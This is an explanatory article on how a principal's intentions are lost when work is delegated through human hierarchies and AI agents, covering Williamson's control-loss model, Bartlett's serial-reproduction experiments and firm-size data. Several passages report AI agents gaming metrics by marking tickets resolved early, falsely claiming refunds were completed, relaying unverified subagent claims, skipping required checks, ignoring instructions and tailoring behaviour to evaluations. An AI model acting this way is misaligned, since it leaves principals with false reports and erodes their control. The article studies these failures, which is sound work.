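# Control and Its Loss When Leaders Delegate to People and AI Agents

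## What does it mean for a leader to control delegated work?

Delegation means handing over a task, with some authority to decide how to do it, from one person or body to another. Organisations depend on it because no manager can do, or even watch, all the work. The *principal* is the person or body whose intention the work should serve. The *delegate* is whoever receives the work, human or machine. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", and their standard definition comes from Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, a principal engages someone by contract to perform a service and gives them some power to make decisions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation also assigns responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for the outcome.

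Suppose the head of customer service at a retailer orders her department to pay every valid refund within two days, but to pay none above $500 without finance's approval. The deadline is a goal, and the approval rule is a *constraint*, a limit on how the department may reach that goal. Ten team leaders direct the hundred clerks who handle the claims.

Her *authority* over these people rests partly on their consent. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote the economist Herbert Simon's 1951 definition: a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, and the worker will generally allow this only within an "area of acceptance". A clerk will handle refunds before exchanges if her team leader tells her to, but she will probably not forge finance's signature.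 Authority on paper can also differ from authority in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an article on AI decision support, takes this distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who argued that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If the head signs whatever list of refunds her team leaders draw up, the team leaders are deciding which refunds to give.

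*Span of control* is the number of delegates that one superior directs. At the retailer, it is ten at each level. A *layer* is one level of the hierarchy. The retailer has three (clerks, team leaders, head), so an order from the head to a clerk crosses two steps of delegation. If nobody could direct more than five people, the same hundred clerks would need twenty team leaders, with four managers between them and the head, making four layers. Each superior would have more time for each subordinate, but messages between the head and the clerks would pass through one more person. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that the net effect can be more control or less.

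An *AI agent* is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task with tools, such as a payment system or a customer database. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that divides a task among other AI agents, called *subagents*. In the refund department, an orchestrator might sort the morning's claims, then have one subagent check receipts and another issue payments. AI agents have a rough counterpart to Simon's area of acceptance. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a current model complies with any request that does not conflict with its safety training or standing instructions. Span of control also applies to AI agents, where the question is how many of them one person can oversee without tiring or missing errors.

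### Control as a fraction

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He wrote this compliance fraction as α, a number between 0 and 1. If the department settles 1,000 claims in a month and settles 900 of them as the head intended, α is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is *control loss*, whatever its cause.

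The arithmetic is easy because the example counts every claim as one intention of equal weight, but real intentions don't divide into equal units. An unapproved refund of $5,000 may matter more to the head than fifty small ones that arrive a day late, so the fraction depends on what she chooses to count. The AI company Anthropic, for example, had AI agents run a small shop. The first agent, Claudius, gave out discounts indiscriminately, so Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour, in charge of it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds, and it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Control tightened much more when measured by discounts alone than when measured by whether the shop stopped being soft with its money.

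Many management writers use "control" to mean the process of supervising, checking and rewarding, whereas Williamson used it to mean the result. A leader who demands daily reports and countersigns every payment exercises a great deal of control in the first sense, but Williamson's α may still be low.

Williamson's most important point is that control loss occurs even when subordinates' objectives are "perfectly consonant with those of their superiors", though disloyalty makes it worse. Suppose the department head once directed ten clerks herself and now directs a hundred through team leaders. She was already fully occupied with the ten, so she can learn about the other ninety only by knowing less about each clerk. She hears about their work through the team leaders, and some detail is lost on the way. Her own instructions are less detailed than before and also have to pass through the team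 leaders. As a result, the department does what she wants less closely, even though nobody has shirked.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further by assuming a subordinate who never cheats and tries to do exactly as the superior asks. Control is still less than perfect (below 1), because the superior gives orders based on imperfect information, and such orders miss their purpose even when the subordinate follows them exactly. The argument rests on a model rather than on measurements, but it implies that even a perfectly obedient AI agent would not give its principal perfect control.

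### Five places where the intention can be lost

*Fidelity* is how closely the outcome of delegated work matches what the principal intended. It can drop when the principal puts the intention into words, when someone passes those words on, when the delegate has aims of its own, when the delegate does the work, and when the delegate reports back. A late refund looks much the same to the customer whichever of these caused it, but each cause needs a quite different remedy.

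The head's order can be read in more than one way. The two days could run from the customer's request or from the arrival of the returned goods, and her clerks count working days from the arrival. A customer who posts a jacket back on a Thursday therefore waits over a week for money that the head wanted her to have by Saturday. An AI agent may apply the $500 approval limit to each payment. Because the refund system makes one payment per item, a customer who returns two $400 phones then receives $800 without finance's approval. Both the clerks' and the agent's readings are reasonable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "specification gap" for a principal's inability to write out an objective completely. Seniority can widen the gap because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an experienced person may assume knowledge that a junior one lacks.

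Next, the instruction has to be passed on. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn break each relay into four steps: one person formulates the message and transmits it, and the next receives it and remembers it before formulating it again. Each step can drop, add or change something. Suppose a team leader comes out of a meeting with the head and tells her clerks to get refunds out in two days, no exceptions. She has left out the finance rule and added "no exceptions". AI agents pass on their work in writing, but that does not help if the message is incomplete. If an orchestrator has the $500 rule in its own instructions but sends the payment subagent only a list of claims and the words "issue these today", the subagent cannot follow the rule.

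A delegate may also understand the order but want something else. If the clerks' bonus depends on closing claims within two days, and a rejected claim counts as closed, a clerk with an awkward case has a reason to call it invalid. An AI agent earns no bonus, but it can behave similarly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about AI agents from eight Reddit forums. One user had measured an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it learned to mark them as resolved before customers confirmed a fix. In the refund department, such an agent would close a claim before the refund was paid.

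Researchers disagree about how to classify such a case. Mittal and colleagues call it "deceptive optimization". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a nearly identical case as a specification gap, because an artificial agent has no interests of its own and merely optimises the objective as written. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious, writing that most present-day agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda, though in controlled settings researchers have caught models tailoring their behaviour to evaluations. One practical test is to consider what the agent would have done with a clearer order. If it would have behaved once the head had written that "resolved" means the customer has the money, the wording was at fault. If it would have found another shortcut to a good score, it has something that works like an aim of its own, wherever that came from. The two cases are usually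 easier to tell apart when the agent is a person.

Execution can fail even when every earlier step has gone well. A clerk transposes two digits of an account number, and the refund goes to a stranger. An AI agent calls the payment system, gets no response, tries again and pays the customer twice. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 agent failures described in 4,367 Reddit posts. In 15.4% of the failures the agent kept running without making progress, in 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved. These figures are shares of reported complaints and don't reliably show how often each failure happens. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users about the same categories, the ranking by experience was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. The study also left out inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem,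 which a principal would count as a loss.

Finally, a leader needs accurate reports of what was done. If a team leader counts refunds as paid once a clerk has approved them, the head reads that 98% went out on time while hundreds sit in a payment queue. An AI agent can report a refund that does not exist at all. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 4,029 runs of simulated retail customer service by models of late 2025 and early 2026. The agents failed in 895 runs. In nearly half of those failures, or roughly one run in ten overall, the closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund or a return, that had not taken place. With more layers of delegation, a false claim can be passed upward. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges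 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

A false report makes the head's next order worse without changing which refunds have been paid. The head will see no reason to hire, clear the queue or ask a different question. Williamson began his article from a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding that leaders of large, authoritarian organisations are likely to end up operating in "purely imaginary worlds".

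### Why fidelity is not the same as a good result

Fidelity measures how closely the outcome matches the intention, but the intention may be mistaken. Suppose two days is too short to check receipts properly. A department that does exactly what its head wants will then pay forged claims, and the company will lose money even though control in Williamson's sense is close to 1.

Luck also affects the outcome of delegated work. Suppose a clerk pays a $900 refund without asking finance. The claim was valid and finance would have agreed, so the accounts look the same as if the clerk had asked. But the head wanted approval first, so part of her intention has failed. AI agents do this often. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the correct end state after skipping a required check or inventing a communication. Between 27% and 78% of the successes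 recorded on a customer-service benchmark contained violations of that general kind. Principals seem to mind such violations. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and others in which users often regretted delegating when an agent had overstepped its authority, even though they rated the final output a success. Bad luck can also lower fidelity when no clerk or agent has done anything wrong, as when a bank outage holds up every payment for a week.

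The harder case is the delegate who knows more than the principal. Suppose the head intends customers with broken kettles to get refunds, but a clerk learns from her calls that many would rather have a new kettle, and starts offering replacements. Replacements please the customers and cost the company less, so fidelity has fallen while value has risen. *Behavioural feasible set* cites the economist Wouter Dessein for the view that a principal should allow this sort of freedom only if the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's to make it safe to rely on what the delegate knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) is more permissive about AI, and allows that a somewhat misaligned but highly capable agent may still be worth delegating to if its abilities make better opportunities available.

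The head cannot always tell an improvement from a lapse. Suppose a clerk holds back forty claims of $480 each, all from one address. If the claims are fraudulent, she has followed the word "valid" and the head's intention better than if she had paid promptly. If they come from a block of flats that received forty faulty washing machines, forty customers are waiting for no good reason. On the day she holds them, the department's figures show forty overdue refunds in either case.

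## How much of an intention survives each layer of a hierarchy?

Suppose 90% of what the head of customer service intends reaches her team leaders intact, and 95% of what reaches them gets through to the clerks. The clerks then receive 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of what the head intended. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn use these percentages to explain the central assumption of Williamson's 1967 model, that losses multiply. A team leader can pass on only what she received, so whatever she misunderstood is lost to everyone below her.

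A hierarchy with n layers has n − 1 steps of delegation. If every step has the same compliance fraction α, the share of the top's intentions that reaches the bottom is α^(n−1). With α at 0.9, that share is 81% after two steps, 59% after five and 35% after ten. The economist Anthony Downs stated the general idea in 1966 as his "Law of Diminishing Control": the larger an organisation becomes, "the weaker is the control over its actions exercised by those at the top". Williamson's model uses this idea to calculate how large a firm can usefully get.

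### Williamson's model, step by step

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version. One person at the top directs s people, each of them directs s more, and so on down to layer n. The bottom layer therefore has s^(n−1) production workers, and everyone above it only manages. If the workers did exactly what the top intended, each would produce one unit. Because only a fraction α^(n−1) of the intention survives, total output is

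(αs)^(n−1).

A production worker earns w₀, and each layer earns β times as much as the layer below, with β greater than 1. The whole wage bill then comes very close to w₀ · s^n / (s − β). If each unit sells for a price P, after the cost of materials, the firm's profit is

P(αs)^(n−1) − w₀ · s^n / (s − β).

Managers' salaries alone would never stop such a firm from growing. With seven subordinates to each superior and pay rising 30% per layer, management adds about 23% to production workers' wages, whether the workforce is a thousand or a million. Martin Beckmann had reached a similar conclusion in 1960. The limit comes from α. An extra layer multiplies the workforce by s but output by only αs, so costs grow faster than revenue and eventually overtake it.

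To find the most profitable number of layers, n*, differentiate profit with respect to n and set the result to zero. This gives

α^(n*−1) = (w₀/P) × s/(s − β) × ln s / ln(αs),

and taking logarithms gives

n* = 1 + [ln(w₀/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(αs))] / ln α.

In this example, s = 7, β = 1.3 and w₀/P = 1/3, so a worker who does exactly what the top wants produces three times her own wage. For α = 0.9, the three terms in the square brackets are −1.099, 0.205 and 0.056, which sum to −0.838. Dividing by ln 0.9, which is −0.105, gives 7.95, and adding 1 gives n* = 8.95. For α = 0.8, the terms sum to −0.771, ln 0.8 is −0.223, and n* is 4.46. Losing 20% at each step instead of 10% roughly halves the number of layers and cuts the production workforce from about 5.2 million to about 830.

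Real hierarchies have whole layers. The table works through them for α = 0.8, counting money in production workers' wages.

| Layers | Production workers | Intention surviving | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 80% | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 49 | 64% | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| 4 | 343 | 51% | 527 | 421 | 106 |
| 5 | 2,401 | 41% | 2,950 | 2,948 | 2 |
| 6 | 16,807 | 33% | 16,522 | 20,639 | −4,117 |

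Four layers are best. Adding a fifth makes the firm seven times larger but eliminates nearly all of its profit, because the people at the bottom then carry out only 41% of what the leaders at the top intend.

At the calculated optimum, 43.3% of the intention survives when α is 0.9, and 46.2% survives when α is 0.8. The firm with better control at each step ends up with slightly worse control overall because it adds more layers. A firm breaks even when the surviving share equals (w₀/P) × s/(s − β), which is 41% here whatever the value of α. In the model, a firm that improves its α keeps adding layers until survival has fallen most of the way to that share. With thinner margins, the firm can tolerate less loss of the intention. If a fully compliant worker produces only twice her wage, the break-even share rises to 61%, and the best hierarchy at α = 0.9 shrinks from nine layers to five.

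The model is much more useful for showing that a limit exists than for locating it. If α rises to 0.95, n* jumps to about 18 layers, with roughly 190 trillion production workers, thousands of times the population of the Earth. This is partly because the firm can sell any quantity at the same price, so only control loss limits its size. The result also depends heavily on α, which Mookherjee points out Williamson assumed rather than derived.

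### Wider spans or more layers?

The formula above keeps the span of control fixed, but a leader can also widen spans to remove layers. The retailer's head can choose between two steps with spans of ten and three steps with spans of five. Suppose α is 0.90 with the wide spans, so that 81% of her intentions reach the clerks. The taller hierarchy does better only if closer attention to each subordinate raises α above about 0.932, because 0.932³ is also about 0.81. If α rises to 0.95, 86% of her intentions get through and the extra layer is worthwhile, but if it rises only to 0.92, 78% get through and she should keep her ten team leaders.

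Williamson extended his model to cover this choice by making α fall as the span widens, using the formula α = e^(−ks²), where s is the span and k is a constant that sets how quickly attention runs out. If k is set so that a span of seven gives an α of 0.90, then a span of five gives 0.95 and a span of ten gives 0.81. Narrow spans therefore preserve far more of the intention, but they are expensive. With a span of two and pay still rising 30% per layer, the wage bill is nearly three times the cost of the production workers alone. Weighing the loss of intention against the wage bill, Williamson found that larger firms should have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee warns that this result seems to depend on the particular formula.

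Spans need not be the same at every level either. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a hierarchy that minimises wages plus the cost of slow decisions, and finds that spans should generally widen towards the bottom. Most managers sit near the bottom, so wide spans save the most salaries there. As speed becomes more important than wages, the best spans at different levels move closer together.

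### Do the losses really multiply?

Williamson based his multiplication on Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people retold a passage along a chain and the content changed drastically. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disagreed in 1980. They modelled the message at each level as b times the message at the level above, plus a random error, and argued that effective monitoring could bring b below one. They concluded that an organisation could grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because it would make a copy more faithful than its original, which they think no amount of monitoring can achieve.

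A standard theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, helps to settle the dispute. Call the head's intention X, the team leader's understanding of it Y, and the clerk's understanding Z. If the clerk learns about the intention only through the team leader, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose the head chooses one of four refund deadlines, and the team leader remembers only that it was one of the two shorter ones. However careful and intelligent the clerk is, she can't work out which of the two the head chose. A monitor who checks her work against the team leader's version can't either, and will enforce the team leader's mistake.

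Marris and Mueller are wrong about a closed chain, because a b below one would shrink the original message along with the errors from earlier steps.

The theorem does not apply when the clerk or the monitor has another source of information about what the head wants. If the head's memo is on the company intranet, an auditor can compare the clerk's work with it and restore the deadline that the team leader forgot. A customer can also restore the deadline by complaining that the website promised two days. Marris and Mueller are right about this kind of monitoring, which is common in real organisations.

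Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also slightly overstate their case about closed chains. If a team leader writes "refund within 2 dasy", the clerk will still read it as "days". This restores no information, because the intended word was recoverable all along, but the clerk carries out more of the intention than a literal reader would. That makes α higher, since α measures how much of the intention is carried out.

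The inequality also doesn't give the rate of loss. Multiplying by the same α at every step is correct only if each person drops the same share of what reaches them. If everyone tends to forget the same sort of thing, such as the rule about finance's approval, the first team leader drops it and those further down have nothing of that sort left to lose. A long chain then does less damage than α^(n−1) predicts. The formula could also underestimate the damage. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn assume in their own model that people distort a message more when it already makes little sense to them.

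Marris and Mueller also held that errors add up instead of multiplying. With a 1% loss per step, the two rules give nearly the same total over five steps. With a 10% loss per step, the total loss after eight steps is 80% if losses add and 57% if they multiply. Addition therefore makes tall hierarchies look worse, so the monitoring, not the additive rule, allowed Marris and Mueller's organisation to grow.

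A leader can add a second source by creating a *dual hierarchy*, in which another chain of authority runs alongside the main one. At the retailer, finance might send its own managers to explain the $500 rule to the clerks. If each chain delivers the rule 81% of the time and the two fail independently, at least one delivers it 96% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because people in both chains could misunderstand the same badly worded rule. The clerks also have to know which version to believe when the two versions conflict.

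*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* reports simulations of this arrangement in hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, using a later version of Williamson's model. The simulations compare dual hierarchies with mentoring and with "cadres", close ties between superiors and subordinates. Dual hierarchies and cadres suited small organisations and those with high staff turnover, while mentoring and cadres suited large ones with low turnover. Where one unit's work depends on another's, the author considers high control at every level essential. Multiplying the fractions of an intention preserved at each step gives a similar result. Three steps at 0.95 preserve 86% of the intention, but only 45% survives if one of them drops to 0.5.

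### Supervision without a limit

Shirking by subordinates, like garbled messages, can push α below one. In 1978 Calvo and Wellisz showed that shirking need not get worse as more managers stand between the owner and the workers.

In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, each worker decides what fraction of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. Workers get paid only for the time they worked if their supervisor checks them, and get the full wage otherwise. If one owner supervises everybody, the firm can't grow very large, because each additional worker makes the others less likely to be checked, so they all work less.

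The owner can avoid this by hiring supervisors and checking them as she checked the workers. She gives each supervisor as many subordinates as she had when she supervised alone, pays the same wage, and keeps the chance of a check the same. Supervisors then face the same choice the workers faced, so they put in the same effort. Their subordinates therefore have the same chance of being checked as before. The same reasoning applies at each layer below, so workers put in the same effort however many layers separate them from the owner.

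Adding layers increases the firm's profit without limit as long as π₁, the profit from the original one-owner firm, exceeds P, the revenue from one person's full week of production. When the firm adds a layer, each full week of supervision brings in another π₁ but costs P, because the supervisor could have been producing. The gain is π₁ − P, however many layers the firm already has. For example, if π₁ is five times P, each week of supervision adds 4P to profit.

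All of this depends on checks being unannounced. If employees know when somebody is watching, they will work only at those times. Keeping a worker busy for half the week then takes half a week of a supervisor's time, and keeping that supervisor busy takes just as much of her own superior's time. The owner eventually has to supply the total, but has only one week of time. When checks come unannounced, one supervisor can keep several people working, and the limit disappears. For the refund department, this suggests that random checks on claims would preserve effort across many layers better than an inspection every Friday at three.

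The result seriously weakens the claim that shirking limits firm size, but it does not refute Williamson's main argument, because everyone in the model knows exactly what the work is and chooses only how much of it to do. Random checks would make a clerk process claims all week, but if her team leader forgot to mention the approval rule, she would process them wrongly.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss Calvo and Wellisz's result altogether, calling its extra assumptions "brave" and writing that Camacho and White refuted the theory mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee, who surveyed the field 28 years later, still presents the result as valid and reports that it holds in several versions meant to be more realistic. In a 1996 version by Datta, owners judge supervisors by their workers' output, and in a 1999 version by Tsumagari, supervisors with overlapping teams check one another's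 reports. In both, firms can still grow indefinitely under plausible conditions. The argument about copying the same arrangement at every layer follows from its premises, but the premises are easier to attack, especially the assumption that supervisors report honestly.

Supervisors may not be honest if workers can bribe them. Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that the owner then has to reward supervisors for revealing what they find, and may have to weaken the workers' incentives so that there is less to gain from a bribe. Such collusion limits the size of a firm in one of Datta's examples, where a larger firm is less likely to catch inconsistencies between audits at different levels, but not in Tsumagari's model, where the firm grows wider instead of adding layers.

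In 1994, Yingyi Qian tried to bring the limit back by combining the two approaches. In Qian's model, revenue depends on the workers' effort multiplied by the effort of every supervisor above them, with each person's effort measured as a fraction of a full week. If nobody can be made to work the full week, every fraction is below one, and a tall enough hierarchy earns almost nothing. Mookherjee objects that the model gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should affect revenue except through the people she supervises. In effect, Qian assumed that losses multiply when he needed to explain why they would.

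Mookherjee concludes that the attempt to derive Williamson's α from incentives is "yet to be fully achieved". The theories he surveys mostly leave out the cost of processing information, which may be the reason hierarchies exist. If everyone could send the owner everything they knew at no cost, and she could commit herself to a complete set of rules, the revelation principle, a standard theorem, implies that she would gain nothing by delegating decisions instead of making them all herself. An economic theory of α would have to explain both why people shirk and why they misunderstand, and as of 2009 no theory combined the two explanations.

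### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The same multiplication can apply when a plan needs agreement from many organisations that don't report to one another. The best-known case comes from *Implementation*, a 1973 book by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts how the US Economic Development Administration funded an aircraft hangar and a terminal in Oakland, California, to create permanent jobs for members of minorities. After several years almost nothing had happened, even though the money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict.

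Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The programme needed a series of approvals, and the participants then had to keep to their agreements. They counted 70 approvals, spread over 30 decision points. If each has a 95% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all 70 succeed is only 2.8%. Even at 99% each, it is slightly under 50%. This reasoning implies that governments should rarely manage to carry out anything complicated.

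Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the arithmetic leaves out what people do when somebody says no. They can ask again. If each office that refuses is asked once more, with the same 95% chance of agreeing, the chance per clearance rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing all 70 rises from 2.8% to 84%. Officials can also bundle the 70 clearances into ten packages. With a 95% chance for each package, the programme has a 60% chance. They can start a bandwagon by first winning over the offices whose consent will persuade the others. Finally, they can reduce the policy so that it needs fewer approvals.

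These percentages illustrate Bowen's tactics and don't measure how well they work. An office that refused because the law forbids the project will refuse again next month, so a second request doesn't always add a new chance of approval. A bundle may be harder to approve than any single item in it. Shrinking the policy makes completion more likely but gives up part of the original intention. If Oakland had built the hangar and dropped the hiring requirement, the programme would have been finished sooner, but it would have lost its purpose.

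Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and concluded that the probability estimates had no empirical basis. He found that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes, and suggested that dependence between organisations may be necessary for success. O'Toole describes the theory as something Pressman and Wildavsky fitted to a gripping story afterwards. Their general claim was that more links between an intention and its result mean a worse match. According to Hupe (2011), in *The Thesis of Incongruent Implementation*, this view was still common among policymakers, though researchers had hardly tested it since Bowen's critique.

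### What the data on firm size show

If control loss limits how large firms can grow, data on real companies should show it, and their sizes offer a first hint. *Diseconomies of Scale* repeats Ronald Coase's 1937 question, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" If growth had no drawbacks, industries should keep concentrating until a single company was left, but they haven't. Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, adds that no American business at the time of his research had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. The firm in Williamson's model has only nine layers, but its 5.8 million production workers far exceed a million employees.

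Competition, antitrust law and limited demand would also stop one firm from taking over everything, so these observations don't identify control loss as the cause. To separate the possible causes, Canbäck collected 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million. He tested four disadvantages of size that Williamson had described in later work: alienated employees, managers insulated from reality, weak incentives, and communication distorted between layers. He also included the advantages of size, which tend to offset the disadvantages and leave little visible relationship between a company's size and its performance.

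Size did bring penalties. The clearest came from insulated management, which Canbäck measured by the age of the company and how long its leaders had worked there. A company that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure grew about 0.6 standard deviations more slowly.

The result for distorted communication, the penalty closest to Williamson's α, was inconclusive. Firms with more layers had slightly lower profits and slightly higher growth, but either difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 21% for the hypothesis as a whole). In *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price analysed the same 784 firms but reported the same hypothesis as confirmed (p < 0.1%).

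The difference probably comes from how the two analyses treat the four penalties. Canbäck's first analysis estimates a separate effect for each. The analysis with Samouel and Price combines them into one underlying factor and uses it to predict performance, with a larger effect on growth than on profit. The factor accounts for 86% of the variation in insulated management but only 16% of the variation in distorted communication. The strong result for communication therefore seems to mean that firms with more layers also tend to have the other problems of large firms. It is much weaker evidence that the layers themselves harmed performance.

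The number of layers is a poor measure of distortion, because a company may add a layer to give its managers fewer people to direct. If that raises α enough, more of the top's intentions will survive. To test Williamson's claim properly, a researcher would have to compare what people at the top say they intended with what people at the bottom did. Canbäck had only organisation charts, annual reports and official filings, which don't allow that comparison.

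Both analyses also found modest support for Williamson's 1975 recommendation to split a large firm into divisions that run their own day-to-day business (p < 0.10 in Canbäck's thesis and p < 0.05 in the later paper). The recommendation fits the 1967 model well, because when the head of a division decides what to make and how to sell it, those decisions cross fewer layers before they reach the people who carry them out.

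## What happens to an instruction when people pass it on?

In a laboratory, psychologists can choose the original message and compare it with what arrives, which Canbäck's records did not allow. Frederic Bartlett, whose experiments Williamson relied on, published his first results in 1920 and described his method at length in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In this method, which he called *serial reproduction*, one person read a passage, put it away and wrote down what they could remember. The next person read only that version and did the same, and so on.

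Bartlett's best-known passage was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale about a young man who joins a war party of ghosts, is wounded without feeling it and dies at sunrise. He also used arguments, drawings and a report of a cricket match. In a summary quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, he reported that names and numbers seldom lasted for more than a few versions, events changed places, descriptions turned into their opposites, and some people passed on the reverse of the original conclusion. When eighteen people drew an owl in turn, each copying the previous drawing, the last one drew a recognisable cat. Many participants still believed they had left out nothing important. A team leader who feels the same way about the head's instructions has no reason to go back and check them.

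Bartlett discussed individual chains and did not calculate error rates. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* reports how much of two stories survived retelling. Eighty students formed sixteen chains of five, and each student read and then wrote out both stories. The stories were "The War of the Ghosts" and "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", an American legend about a driver whose passenger turns out to have died two years earlier. The researchers divided each story into about 120 details, often single words such as "two" or "night", and about 20 themes, such as a hunting or fishing trip. Averaged over all five positions in the chain, the students' versions contained 24% of the details of the hitchhiker story and 21% of those of the ghost story. They kept about 59% of the themes.

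The first students in the chains kept more details than anyone after them, but the third, fourth and fifth did not differ measurably in how many they kept. Most of the loss therefore came at the start, not at the constant rate in Williamson's formula, perhaps because people tend to forget the same sorts of detail. With only sixteen chains, though, the researchers could have missed a small further decline.

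A chain's losses might just be ordinary forgetting, since people also forget things they never pass on. Henry Roediger and colleagues tested this in *Bartlett revisited* (2014) by having some people recall a list of words repeatedly while others passed the list from person to person. They used lists that tend to produce a false memory. For example, many people who study a list containing "bed", "rest" and "awake" remember seeing "sleep", which isn't on it. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott had found that people recalled the missing word 40% of the time after studying lists of 12 words, and 55% of the time in a second experiment.

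In the 2014 experiment, people who recalled the list repeatedly remembered just as many real words each time. When the list passed along a chain of people, the number of real words fell markedly. False words appeared at a steady rate in both conditions, so they made up a growing share of the list as it moved along the chain. If the first person writes down eight real words and one false one, and the last person writes down four real words and one false one, the false share rises from a ninth to a fifth. The false word may last because the remaining real words still suggest it to each new reader. Similarly, a team leader's plausible guess about how refunds work could outlast the head's actual rules.

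### Why the approval rule is more fragile than the deadline

The head's order sets a two-day deadline and requires finance to approve refunds above $500. People can get the approval rule wrong at any of the four steps of relaying it: formulating, sending, receiving and remembering.

When a team leader prepares her briefing, she may remember the rule but leave it out because most claims are for less than $100. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on how culture spreads, describes attempts to find out whether people lose information because they don't notice it, forget it or choose not to pass it on. It helps the head to know which has happened, because a reminder would do nothing for a team leader who left the rule out on purpose.

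An instruction can fail to reach people in full for ordinary reasons. For example, the team leader might post all of it in a chat group, but the clerks' phones show only the first line, which is about the deadline.

What the clerks take in also depends on what is already on their minds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a 1941 experiment in which Tresselt and Spragg gave people information beforehand to put them in a particular frame of mind. This changed how much they distorted a message and in which direction. Clerks who have spent the morning apologising for late refunds will probably notice "two days" more than "finance".

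Remembering gets harder with time. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), people recalled a story again after delays of up to six months. They distorted a larger share of the material as the delay grew, and after long delays they also added statements of their own. Clerks rehearse the deadline all day because they use it on every claim, but they may not need the approval rule for weeks, until somebody returns a $900 television.

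People who pass on an instruction can omit part of it, add to it or alter it. If a team leader omits the approval rule, her clerks hear "pay every valid refund within two days" and send out the $900 at once. If she adds that finance has a day to object, they will treat finance's silence as consent. If she alters "finance's approval" to "a team leader's approval", a clerk will get a signature from the wrong person. That clerk will be harder to catch than one who never heard the rule, because the clerk can show an approval.

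The deadline can change too, from "two days" to "two working days" or just "quickly". But the clerks will still know to hurry, much as the students kept many of the themes after losing most of the details. The approval rule is almost all detail: an amount, a department, and the order of two steps. A clerk who remembers only that it had something to do with large refunds can't apply it.

The instruction also still sounds complete without the approval rule. A clerk told only to "pay every valid refund within two days" would see nothing missing, whereas one who heard only the approval rule would soon ask when to pay everybody else. Customers will remind the department of a forgotten deadline, but they won't complain about being paid without finance's approval.

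All of this is an inference from experiments with stories and word lists, and one of Bartlett's observations counts against it. Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he saw small details survive remarkably well even when they seemed trivial or unconnected to anything else. Clerks might remember an odd rule because it is odd. To make the approval rule last, the head could try making it odder, for instance by having clerks put every refund above $500 in a red folder.

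### How far does an office resemble the laboratory?

Participants in Bartlett's experiments normally read the passage and wrote it out, though Williamson described the experiments as oral. They lost so much because they had to give up the text before writing. An office can avoid this by forwarding the text, so the head's email can pass through ten managers and reach the clerks unchanged. Even so, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note that people misinterpret even carefully written formal texts. Managers often summarise as well, and a team leader who cuts a two-page memo to three lines has to drop most of it, even with the original in front of her.

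Some researchers now have people pass a message on by speech. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, an experimenter tells the first person a short passage, and that person can rehearse it alone before telling it to the next. Few team leaders rehearse a briefing, and their clerks can interrupt with questions. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied rumours in the 1940s, made a similar objection to laboratory chains, but added that listeners in ordinary life seldom use the chance to question the speaker.

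Firms also repeat important messages, whereas a laboratory chain usually gives each person one account from one source. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites an experiment in which information survived better when people learned it once from each of two people than twice from the same person. That favours a dual hierarchy, in which a clerk hears the approval rule from finance as well as from her team leader. Hearing a wrong amount twice from the team leader will only make the clerk more confident in it.

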